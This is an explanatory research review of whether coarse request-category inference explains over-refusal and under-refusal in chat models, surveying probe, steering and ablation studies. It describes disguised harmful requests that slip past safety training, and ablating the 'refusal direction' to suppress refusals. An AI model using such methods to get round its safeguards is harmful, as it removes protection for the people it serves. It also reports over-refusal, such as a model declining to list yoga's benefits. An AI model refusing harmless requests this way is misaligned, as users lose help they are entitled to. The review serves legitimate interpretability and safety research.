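# Does early inference of request category drive refusal errors in chat models?

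## What the hypothesis claims and what would count for or against it

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to reply to people's requests in conversation. Part of the training teaches the model to refuse requests that would help someone do harm and to answer the rest. This mostly works, but models sometimes refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones.

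One failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Safety-trained models have refused questions like "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question about how to force a program to stop. The opposite failure is under-refusal, in which a model answers a request it was trained to refuse. A typical case is the disguised request, a harmful request worded so that the harm is hard to recognise.

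The hypothesis is appealing because a single mechanism would explain two opposite errors. On this account, the model sorts a request into a coarse category and decides whether to refuse mostly on that basis. It considers the specifics (the action, its object, the purpose, the context) too late or gives them too little weight. The model refuses the programmer's question because it groups it with questions about violence, and answers the disguised request because it groups it with innocent ones. However, it is easy to state the hypothesis so loosely that no experiment could count against it.

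The basic way to test the hypothesis is with a minimal pair, which is a harmful request and a harmless one that differ in a single detail. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for over-refusal, pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Only the object of the verb changes, so a model that treats the two alike has missed the detail that makes one of them harmful.

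### From the request to the first word of the reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a typical model, and this list is the token's activation. The activation then passes through a stack of layers. The 13 chat models that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined have between 18 and 80 layers. Each layer adds something to the list it receives:

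new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

In these models, the attention part brings in information only from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the information gathered at each token. At every layer, the activation at "kill" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "a Python process" or "a person". The activations can differ only from the first token where the wording differs.

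After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. In a chat, the software places a few marker tokens after the user's text to show that the model's turn has begun. The first token of the reply comes from the activation at the last of these markers.

A model that writes no reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that this token is already part of the reply, so it begins a "Sorry" or a "Sure". "Decide" here means only that the computation now favours one kind of opening over the other.

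Each model that Arditi and colleagues studied began its refusals with one of a few stock phrases, so they estimated the chance of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of those opening tokens, without generating a reply. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) likewise uses early signals in a model's output to predict the type of response. This shortcut is less reliable with newer models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), counting opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who read the full replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5 the count was too low, at 7.0% against 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational tone. A provider may also block requests with a separate classifier, and theories about the model's layers don't apply to those refusals.

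### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers find out what a model represents at some layer by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes that layer's activations as input. They might collect layer-5 activations from requests about drugs and requests about cooking, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy means information about the topic is available at layer 5.

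A probe's success in detecting a property does not mean that the model uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the probe causality problem in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They note that later layers may never use what the probe detected, and that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the same view and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

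Testing whether a model uses a direction *v* in its activation space requires intervening on the activation *h*. Steering adds a multiple of *v*, giving *h* + α*v*. Ablation removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* if *v* has length 1. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). If either intervention changes the model's replies, the direction has some causal influence on them. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on refused and on answered requests. Removing it suppresses refusal.

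Interventions can also give misleading results. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may disturb several features (activation patterns that researchers can tie to a concept) at once. It may also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. An ablation that has no effect proves little, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

### Three claims in one

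The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

1. Order: the model represents the category of a request before it represents the specifics.
2. Cause: that representation of the category drives the choice between refusing and answering.
3. Errors: over-refusals and under-refusals cluster where the category and the specifics disagree.

Probes can test the claim about order. Reading the category at layer 3 but the decisive detail only at layer 15 would support the claim, and finding that both become readable together would count against it. But this order alone would not show that early inference causes refusal errors, because a model could well represent the category first, fully use the specifics in later layers and never make a mistake.

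The hypothesis is mainly a causal claim, which only interventions can establish. A good test would copy the part of the activation that carries the category from one request into another, leaving the second request's specifics unchanged. Refusals that follow the copied category would support the claim, and refusals that follow the specifics would count against it. The category is hard to isolate, though, because most harmful requests in a typical dataset come from risky topics. A direction that a researcher labels "weapons" may therefore also carry a good deal of information about whether a request is harmful.

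The claim about errors can be tested without access to the model's internals, using a set of requests in which category and specifics vary independently. It already has some support. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed three small models through safety training and found that refusals of harmful requests rose together with refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful. They attribute this to the model learning to refuse one request and, as a result, also refusing others that it processes in a similar way, as the hypothesis would lead us to expect. But two requests can be similar because they share a category or because they share the word "kill", and the similarity measure does not distinguish these cases. Most of the rival explanations also predict the same clustering, so testing this claim can more easily refute the hypothesis than confirm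 it.

### What "early" can mean

Writers on refusal use "early" for three different things.

"Early" can refer to depth, meaning the model's first layers. Every token goes through all the layers, so a category inferred in the first layers may still be based on the complete request.

"Early" can mean while the model is still reading, before it has processed the whole request. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, using a second model that translates activations into plain language. The translations marked unsafe clinical requests as harmful while the model was still reading them and, in the researchers' interpretation, before it had decided whether to refuse. A model can evidently register a request as harmful early, but this doesn't show that it decides to refuse that early. Translations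 of this kind can also reflect the translating model's own knowledge instead of what the activations contain. In addition, the model has access to the entire request when it produces the first word of its reply, so an impression formed halfway through can determine the reply only if later processing fails to correct it.

Finally, "early" can mean before the model has written any reasoning. This sense matters only for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, has a harmfulness signal that exists before deliberation starts and is separable from both the written reasoning and refusal. That signal may not settle whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues found in four other reasoning models that refusal depended partly on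 which chain of thought the model happened to write, so the choice was not fully settled when the writing began.

A finding about one of these senses does not carry over to the others. For example, even if a probe can decode a category from layer 2, the model could still correct that category in its third sentence of reasoning.

### Topic and task

"Category" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a request's topic, such as explosives or drugs, or its task, such as translating or summarising. A request to translate a threatening letter into French combines an alarming topic with a harmless task. A model would tend to refuse this request if it sorted by topic, but translate the letter if it sorted by task.

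In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied combinations of this sort in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis applied to sensitive text. A probe identified which of five tasks the model faced with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6, whereas the difference between refused and answered requests became readable more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. This appears to be the order that the hypothesis requires, but every translation request in the experiment opened with much the same instruction, so a probe at the first layer needed to do little more than detect the word "translate". The researchers expected the high early accuracy for that reason. The result also concerns tasks, while the Python example is about a mistaken topic. It doesn't show whether the model sorts topics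 early, or whether either kind of sorting leads to refusals.

### A toy model

Some arithmetic shows how one rule could produce both errors. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has measured them in a real model. Let *c* be how risky the category looks and *d* how harmful the specifics are, each between 0 and 1. The model refuses if

*w_c*·*c* + *w_d*·*d* > 0.5

where the weights *w_c* and *w_d* set how much each consideration counts.

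| Request | *c* | *d* | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08, answers | 0.03, answers |
| Openly harmful | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92, refuses | 0.97, refuses |
| Harmless, risky-looking category | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56, refuses (error) | 0.21, answers |
| Disguised | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28, answers (error) | 0.73, refuses |

With the category-heavy weights, the model refuses any wholly harmless request whose *c* exceeds 0.625 and answers any fully harmful one whose *c* is 0.375 or less. With the other weights, neither error occurs, because a request with *d* = 0 scores at most 0.3 and one with *d* = 1 scores at least 0.7. The two versions agree on the ordinary request and the openly harmful one, so a test of only obvious cases could not distinguish them.

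The formula doesn't include when *c* and *d* are computed. The model could compute *c* long before *d* under either set of weights, and the errors come entirely from the weighting. Early recognition of the category therefore cannot by itself explain wrong refusals.

A model with sound weights can also behave badly. Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, but the disguise leads the model to compute *d* as 0 when the true value is 1. The score is then 0.03 and the model answers. From the outside, this error looks the same as the category-heavy model's, but it has a different cause.

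### The rivals and what they predict

Refusal errors may instead arise because the model judges harm correctly but converts that judgement badly into a decision to refuse or answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last token of the full prompt, after the marker tokens. For harmless requests that the model would go on to refuse, activations at the first point were close to those of other harmless requests, while at the second they were close to those of refused requests. This explanation predicts that probes will find the correct judgement of harm inside the model even when the reply is wrong. The category hypothesis, in its simplest form, predicts that the judgement itself will be biased towards what is typical of the category. Both could be partly right, since a risky-looking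 category might disrupt the conversion. To tell these possibilities apart, one could take requests that the model has judged correctly and check whether its remaining refusal errors still follow the category.

A simpler possibility is that the model reacts to single words or phrases, regardless of category. Röttger and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2023 and called it lexical overfitting. If "killing" appears in the training data mostly in requests that should be refused, for example, the word itself comes to trigger refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extends the idea to innocent wording. After the overtly harmful words are removed from a harmful training example, the remaining phrasing can still trigger refusal, and harmless requests that the model rejects lie closer to such phrasing in activation space than those it accepts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that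 formulaic openings in the training replies can make the model more sensitive to surface cues. Rephrasing a request without changing its category should change the outcome if the wording causes the refusal, but make little difference if the category does.

One of Röttger's observations fits the word account badly. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, mostly recognised when a violent-sounding question was about a video game but refused anyway, sometimes mentioning the game in its refusal. The mention shows that the model had processed the context, but it came after the refusal had begun, so it does not show that the context affected the first word of the response.

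A rival explanation for why models answer disguised requests is that they never recognise the harmful content. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so the model understands some requests that don't trigger what it learned about safety. If so, probes should find no sign of harm at any layer when the model answers a disguised request. A clear internal signal of harm followed by a helpful answer would count against this explanation. It also doesn't cover over-refusal, so the programmer's question would need a separate explanation.

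The remaining rival explanation is that a wrong first word leads the rest of the reply astray. As Wei and colleagues also argued, a model's training on ordinary text strongly favours continuing an answer over abruptly reversing it. If so, changing the opening words should change the outcome even when the request stays the same, and models that reason before replying should have more chances to recover. The opening doesn't always determine the rest, though, since GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. This account can explain why a mistake persists, but it needs one of the other explanations to show why "Sorry" became the likelier first word.

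## How early a model can tell what kind of request it has received

The claim about order is that a model represents a request's category before its specifics. Most experiments instead measure how many layers a model needs before a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The results range from the first layer to past the middle of the network, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test requests and measure.

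### Training a probe at every layer

The researcher runs a few hundred labelled requests through the model and, at every layer, saves the activation of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole request. The researcher then fits a separate probe for each layer. A common choice, which *NeuroBreak* (2025) uses, is

probability of "harmful" = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *h* is (3, 4), *w* is (1, −1) and *b* is 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so the probe labels the request harmless.

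Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels. The probe's score is its accuracy on requests left out of training. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, guessing scores 50%.

Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a powerful classifier could learn to solve the task by itself, so its success would reveal little about the model.

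### The staged picture

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained such probes on five families of open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful questions from three published test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones. The probes did no better than guessing before the first layer, but their accuracy approached 80% after it and exceeded 95% a few layers later. The results were similar for base models, which have learned to predict text but had no safety training. The researchers concluded that models learn to tell ethical from unethical requests during their original training on text.

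The jump at the first layer is less impressive than it looks, because a probe at that depth could reach 80% largely from which words the request contains. The last token is the same marker whatever the user wrote, so its activation contains nothing about the request before the first layer. The first attention step then mixes in information from the earlier tokens, which have barely interacted with each other yet.

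This early recognition is the first of three stages in Zhou and colleagues' account. To study the other two, they applied the model's final output step to activations from intermediate layers to see which words those activations favoured. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, activations from around layers 16 to 24 favoured positive words like "glad" for harmless requests and negative words like "sorry" for harmful ones. The last layers then turned this rough positive or negative signal into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Base models showed no such signal in the middle layers, so Zhou and colleagues credited safety training with linking early recognition to refusal.

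They also replaced the last token's activation, about two thirds of the way up the model's layers, with an average from five harmless requests while the model was producing its first token. Llama-3-8B then answered 23.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.2%, but Llama-2-7B answered only 1.7%, up from none. The replacement overwrites everything the last token has gathered by that layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the increase came from removing the category, a specific detail or an already formed refusal.

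### Why other studies find nothing in the lowest layers

Some later work appears to contradict the first stage. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token's activations within 500 pairs of ordinary requests and within 500 pairs of one ordinary and one harmful request. The measure was cosine similarity, which is how closely two activations point in the same direction. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two kinds of pair were almost equally similar in the earliest layers, and a gap appeared only in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that the lower layers process harmful and ordinary requests identically. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) repeated this kind of test with several sets of harmful requests and found the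 same pattern each time.

"Identically" is too strong, because cosine similarity compares whole activations and a probe needs only one small, consistent difference. If every ordinary request had the activation (10, 0.1) and every harmful one had (10, −0.1), the two would point about one degree apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number would separate them perfectly. A probe can therefore detect a difference before it is large enough to noticeably lower the cosine similarity.

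Zhou and colleagues found both results. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups only after eight or nine layers in most models. Their probes had passed 95% accuracy well before that.

The layer at which a request's category becomes detectable can depend on the type of probe, even when both probes are simple. In a harder test, probes had to classify requests as ordinary, openly harmful or disguised, a task where guessing scores about 33%. After the first layer of Mistral-7B, a linear classifier scored 39% and a small neural network scored 98%. The linear classifier could not reliably separate the categories until several layers later.

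Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests at each layer, and measured how far each request's activation pointed along it. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, this value stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended strongly positive. For harmless requests, it had no consistent trend. Results were similar for models from three other families. The layer where the rise became noticeable depended on the type of harm, at about layer 7 for disguised requests and about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

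Their control experiments also give some reason for caution about early signals. A classifier using these measurements from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms. With only the lowest third of the layers, it scored 80.4. But it still scored 77.2 when it used all layers with random directions instead of the fitted ones. Much of the early performance evidently doesn't require a direction that specifically represents harm.

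The choice of harmless requests matters at least as much as the measure. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, once with harmless requests that were easy to tell from the harmful ones and once with close look-alikes. Accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers with the easy requests, but substantially later with the look-alikes. *NeuroBreak* also found a late peak on a set of requests that included attacks. Its probes scored as low as 76% in the shallow layers and peaked at 93% in the later ones.

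Telling a question about explosives from one about cakes requires only the topic, but telling two questions about explosives apart requires the specifics. If the model represents the topic first, probe accuracy should peak later for the second comparison, and it does. This is the best support for the claim that the topic is represented before the specifics, but it is indirect. The decisive detail may have been partly readable long before the peak. And if the explosives and cake questions use different words, a probe might separate them without the model representing any category.

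### What a probe may have learned instead

That last possibility is serious because a typical harmful test set is full of words like "bomb" and "hack", which are rare in everyday requests. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the token at each position from its activation. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Refusal studies mostly use the last token instead, but the result suggests that individual words are easiest to recover in the same layers where early recognition is supposed to happen.

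Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what probes for harmful requests learn in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes scored above 98% on new requests from the same datasets but much lower on other harmful datasets, with one probe on Llama-3.1-8B falling from 99.5% to 29.0%. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, mostly scored above 95% on the original datasets, so the probes' high scores there are weak evidence that they detect anything deeper than wording.

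They then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In one dataset, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B still labelled about four fifths of the rewritten requests harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, the probe classified 96% correctly, so it had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. The probes also wrongly labelled as harmful 40 to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, the set that includes the question about killing a Python process.

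These failures weaken two parts of the staged account. Probes on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.9% on familiar data but 23.3% on another harmful dataset, so high accuracy in an early layer need not mean that the model has recognized harm. Base models gave much the same results as safety-trained ones. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this similarity as a sign that models learn ethical concepts before safety training, but probes that rely on wording would also give similar results, because both kinds of model process the same text.

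A model may be able to tell safe requests from unsafe ones even when probes perform poorly. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. But those datasets contained clear cases, so the result doesn't show that the models would judge look-alikes equally well.

The same uncertainty affects a finding that seems to directly support the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on harmful and ordinary requests, then applied them to harmless requests from a test set for over-refusal. The probes classified most of these as harmful, and the researchers concluded that the model itself fails to distinguish them from harmful requests. But the mistake may be the probes' alone, if they reacted to alarming words that the model handles correctly in a later step.

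Activations carry some moral information beyond vocabulary. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 200 pairs of moral and immoral texts with closely matched wording, such as the same action with a different motive. Probes trained on some types of pair and tested on others scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that used only the words. However, these texts were not requests.

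### Two controls

A probe can also fit its training labels without having learned anything. An activation in a mid-sized model contains about 4,000 numbers, so with 50 requests, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce the labels, whatever they are.

A shuffled-label control tests whether a probe has merely memorized its training data. The researcher assigns the labels at random and trains the probe again. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, did this with 48 questions, half politically sensitive in China and half matched controls. Probes on Qwen3-8B reproduced the random labels perfectly on the training questions from layer 3 onward, but scored only about 50% on questions left out of training. On such held-out questions, probes trained with the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. In a set this small, high accuracy on the training data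 is therefore not evidence that a probe has found a real distinction between the categories.

Passing this control shows that the labels correspond to a real difference in the activations, but it doesn't identify that difference. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of the control on their harmless questions alone. With random labels, average accuracy was close to 50% for most models and never above 68%. When they instead labelled the questions by the model that wrote them, the probes could tell GPT-4's from Claude's about 95% of the time. The two sets covered very similar topics, and the researchers could not say what distinguished them. The harmful questions in their main experiment came from different sources than the harmless ones, so a probe could have scored well there by detecting the source.

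The second control tests the probe on a category left out of its training. For example, a researcher might train it on five topics and test it on a sixth, so words that occur only in the first five don't help. In the political experiment, Frank found accuracies of 94 to 100% on held-out topics at each model's best layer. The layer at which probes became accurate varied by topic. In Qwen3-8B, probes classified questions about Tiananmen and COVID perfectly by layer 3, but for Tibet their accuracy was only 62.5% at layers 6 to 9 and 87.5% by layer 12. No topic had more than eight questions, so a single question could change a topic's score by at least 12.5 percentage points.

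A probe that fails this control may still detect individual topics, and the claim about order requires only that the model recognise topics early. But the researcher can no longer say that the probe detects harm in general. Frank also found that probes separate food from technology perfectly at every layer tested, at least on their training data, which nobody would take as evidence of a safety mechanism.

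Neither control detects a feature that all the harmful categories share. If requests about weapons, drugs and fraud all begin with "Write a tutorial on", holding out the drug requests still leaves that phrase in both the training and test sets.

### Harm or grammatical form

An experiment posted on an online forum looked at one such shared feature, the grammatical form of a sentence. Its author wrote 20 sets of four matched sentences. Each set had a harmful and a neutral imperative ("Write a tutorial on how to make a candle") and a harmful and a neutral declarative ("Candles are wax objects…"). The author then measured where all 80 sentences fell along a direction meant to separate refusal from compliance, in nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters.

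Imperative versus declarative form mattered far more than harmful versus neutral content. Partial eta squared averaged 0.638 for form and 0.083 for content. This measure is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

In 77% of the quadruplets, the neutral sentence scored higher along the direction than the harmful one, which the author called an inverted effect of content. The author's explanation is that the direction measures how closely a sentence resembles a typical instruction, and that rare words like "ransomware" weaken the resemblance.

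The experiment doesn't show that the standard refusal direction tracks grammar. The standard direction comes from refused and answered requests, but the author extracted this one from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and averaged activations over all the tokens of a sentence. A model also has good reason to treat a declarative sentence about bombs differently from a request, since it contains no request. However, when the author tried a second direction, built from the differences between harmful and neutral imperatives, form still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006. For probes, the harmful and harmless requests should therefore match in form as well as in vocabulary.

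### Readable early, used later

Even if a probe passes every control and detects the request category at layer 3, later layers might not use that information. Experiments that change the model suggest that the lowest layers contribute little directly to refusal.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on sets of 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying the first five layers produced 0 to 3 refusals per set, while copying the feed-forward weights of all layers produced 4 to 27. The researchers also ran six searches in which they added feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most effective block at each step. In all six, they added layers 8 to 11 first.

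This fits the staged account, in which safety training mostly changes what happens after the model recognizes the kind of request. The early layers may still matter. Both models in a pair already had working early layers from their original training, so copying those layers between them would change little even if the later layers depended on them completely.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) intervened on groups of tokens at different layers and measured the effect on the model's output. The average effect was below 0.05 in the early layers, near zero in the middle layers and much larger in the late ones. The middle-layer result seems to conflict with the importance of layers 8 to 11 in the weight-copying experiment, but the intervention measured harmful output in a finished model, while weight copying tested which weights carry refusal into a new one. Neither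 experiment changed a request's category while keeping its specifics the same, so neither can show whether the category drives the refusal.

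## How a recognised request is turned into a refusal

A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. It refuses only if a later computation makes "Sorry" a more likely first word than "Sure". The causal claim is that a coarse request category drives this computation.

### The refusal direction

On the simplest account, refusal depends on a single direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues extracted one from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the marker tokens after the user's text, averaged them separately for the two sets and took the difference:

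*r* = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate for every layer and marker token. They tried the candidates on 64 other instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, with little other effect on the model. Chat models refuse nearly all openly harmful instructions and few ordinary ones, so in practice *r* is also the difference between refused and answered requests.

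To remove the direction, they scaled *r* to length 1 (*r̂*) and ablated it at all layers and tokens. To add it, they steered with the unscaled *r* at all tokens, but only in the layer *r* came from.

Removing the direction does not exactly undo adding *r*. Suppose the harmful average is (6, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Then *r* is (5, 0) and *r̂* is (1, 0). Adding *r* to the harmless average gives (6, 2), the harmful average. Removing the direction from the harmful average gives (0, 2) rather than the harmless average, because removal sets the first number to 0 instead of returning it to 1.

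Removing and adding the direction both worked in all 13 models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, and removing the direction sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga for physical health on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

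Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. That establishes a causal influence, but not what the direction represents. The harmful instructions came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday instructions. The two averages therefore differ in topic, in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse, and *r* mixes all of these. In the yoga reply, the model may have treated yoga as a dangerous topic, judged the request harmful, or simply begun a refusal and then produced a reason for it. Zhao and colleagues try to distinguish some of these possibilities with a separate harmfulness direction.

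There is direct evidence that *r* carries more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed it from seven models and gave them TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Every model's score fell, and Gemma 2 9B's dropped from 61.1 to 52.8. They then found another direction by training instead of averaging, adjusting a random direction until adding it produced refusals and removing it suppressed them without changing replies to harmless requests. Removing this trained direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score only to 56.7.

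### One signal or several

The trained direction was not the only one that worked. Wollschläger and colleagues went on to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and found that these regions can take the shape of a cone. A cone of this kind consists of all the combinations

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*s are perpendicular directions of length 1 and none of the λs is negative. With *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4). The restriction matters because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

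They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Researchers found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where removing one leaves the other's cosine similarity to the activations unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each new direction had less effect than those before it, but removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways.

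The training procedure used no category labels and the same target replies for every direction, so these results don't suggest that different directions correspond to different request categories, such as weapons or drugs.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests that lack necessary information and requests for something the model cannot do. For each kind, they took the average activation on prompts that call for a refusal and subtracted the average on harmless prompts, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

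The directions for different kinds of prompt differed by more than sampling noise. Fresh samples of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities above 0.95, while similarities between kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The safety-related kinds were the most similar to one another. In Gemma, the similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, but only 0.40 between crime and missing information.

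The researchers then steered along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In a separate test, they removed a single safety-derived direction and counted how many of Gemma's original refusals remained. The table shows Gemma's results for seven of the kinds.

| Reason to refuse | Similarity to the general safety direction | Harmful / harmless prompts refused after steering | Refusals left after removing a safety direction |
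|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 100% / 100% | 6% |
| Too ambiguous to answer | 0.31 | 96% / 93% | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 98% / 97% | 45% |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 100% / 97% | 45% |
| Missing information | 0.13 | 92% / 94% | 34% |

Joad and colleagues conclude from the steering results that the directions act as one shared control knob, which raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. But strong steering can hide differences between the directions, because their effects look alike once a model refuses almost everything. At moderate strengths, the effects differ. In Llama, one moderate setting of the general safety direction raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 57%, while the same setting of the missing-information direction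 left them at 44%. In Qwen, the missing-information direction had almost no effect even at the strength used for the main results.

Removal gives a clearer sign of separate parts, since refusals unrelated to safety often remained after a safety direction was removed. But the results depend heavily on which prompts are used to compute the direction. On a pooled set of Gemma's refusals, none of the 11 directions reversed more than about 14%, and the general safety direction reversed only 1.8%. Directions computed from mixed prompts reversed far more, up to 81%. One way of sampling the mixture averaged 46% over five draws.

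To find out what the directions share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with refused rather than answered prompts. Any two lists shared more than 700 features. The features outside this overlap included some tied to particular domains or styles, such as legal disclaimers or a terse "I don't understand". Some of the overlap may come from the study's design, because ten of the 11 kinds were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts. A feature that is rare in that pool would appear on all ten lists.

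The specific parts affect how the model refuses. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for prompts that treat it as a person, all 25 classified replies cited its limits as an AI. The effect was weaker elsewhere. For example, the same kind of direction in Llama most often produced safety refusals, at 48%.

An informal forum update, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, reports a sharper division, with two almost perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm in models of about 9 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, though the forum researchers used features instead of average differences, and subtracting a common harmless average makes any two directions more alike. They say they cannot yet prove that their directions are causally distinct. One of the two seems to reflect mostly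 vocabulary.

### From particular harms to a general signal

Directions summarise many requests at once. To see how a single request leads to a refusal, Anthropic traced individual replies from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). The researchers built attribution graphs, which map how features raise or lower one another's activation and contribute to a single output token. The model usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so they traced backwards from "I".

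The researchers found that features for particular harms, such as assassination, blackmail or software backdoors, feed into general "harmful request" features, which then feed features that promote a refusal. The particular features respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the model's initial training on text, while the general ones respond mainly in conversations when a user asks for something harmful. When the researchers extracted features from pretraining text alone, they found very few related to refusal. They hypothesise that pretraining teaches the model many separate harms and that fine-tuning, the later training that makes it a chat model, combines these into a general signal. Confirming this would require snapshots of the model taken during training.

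Of the evidence available, this arrangement most closely matches the mechanism that the category hypothesis describes. Many different requests produce the same general signal, which marks a request as harmful but doesn't preserve its details. Whether that loss causes errors depends on what the model takes into account before the signal forms.

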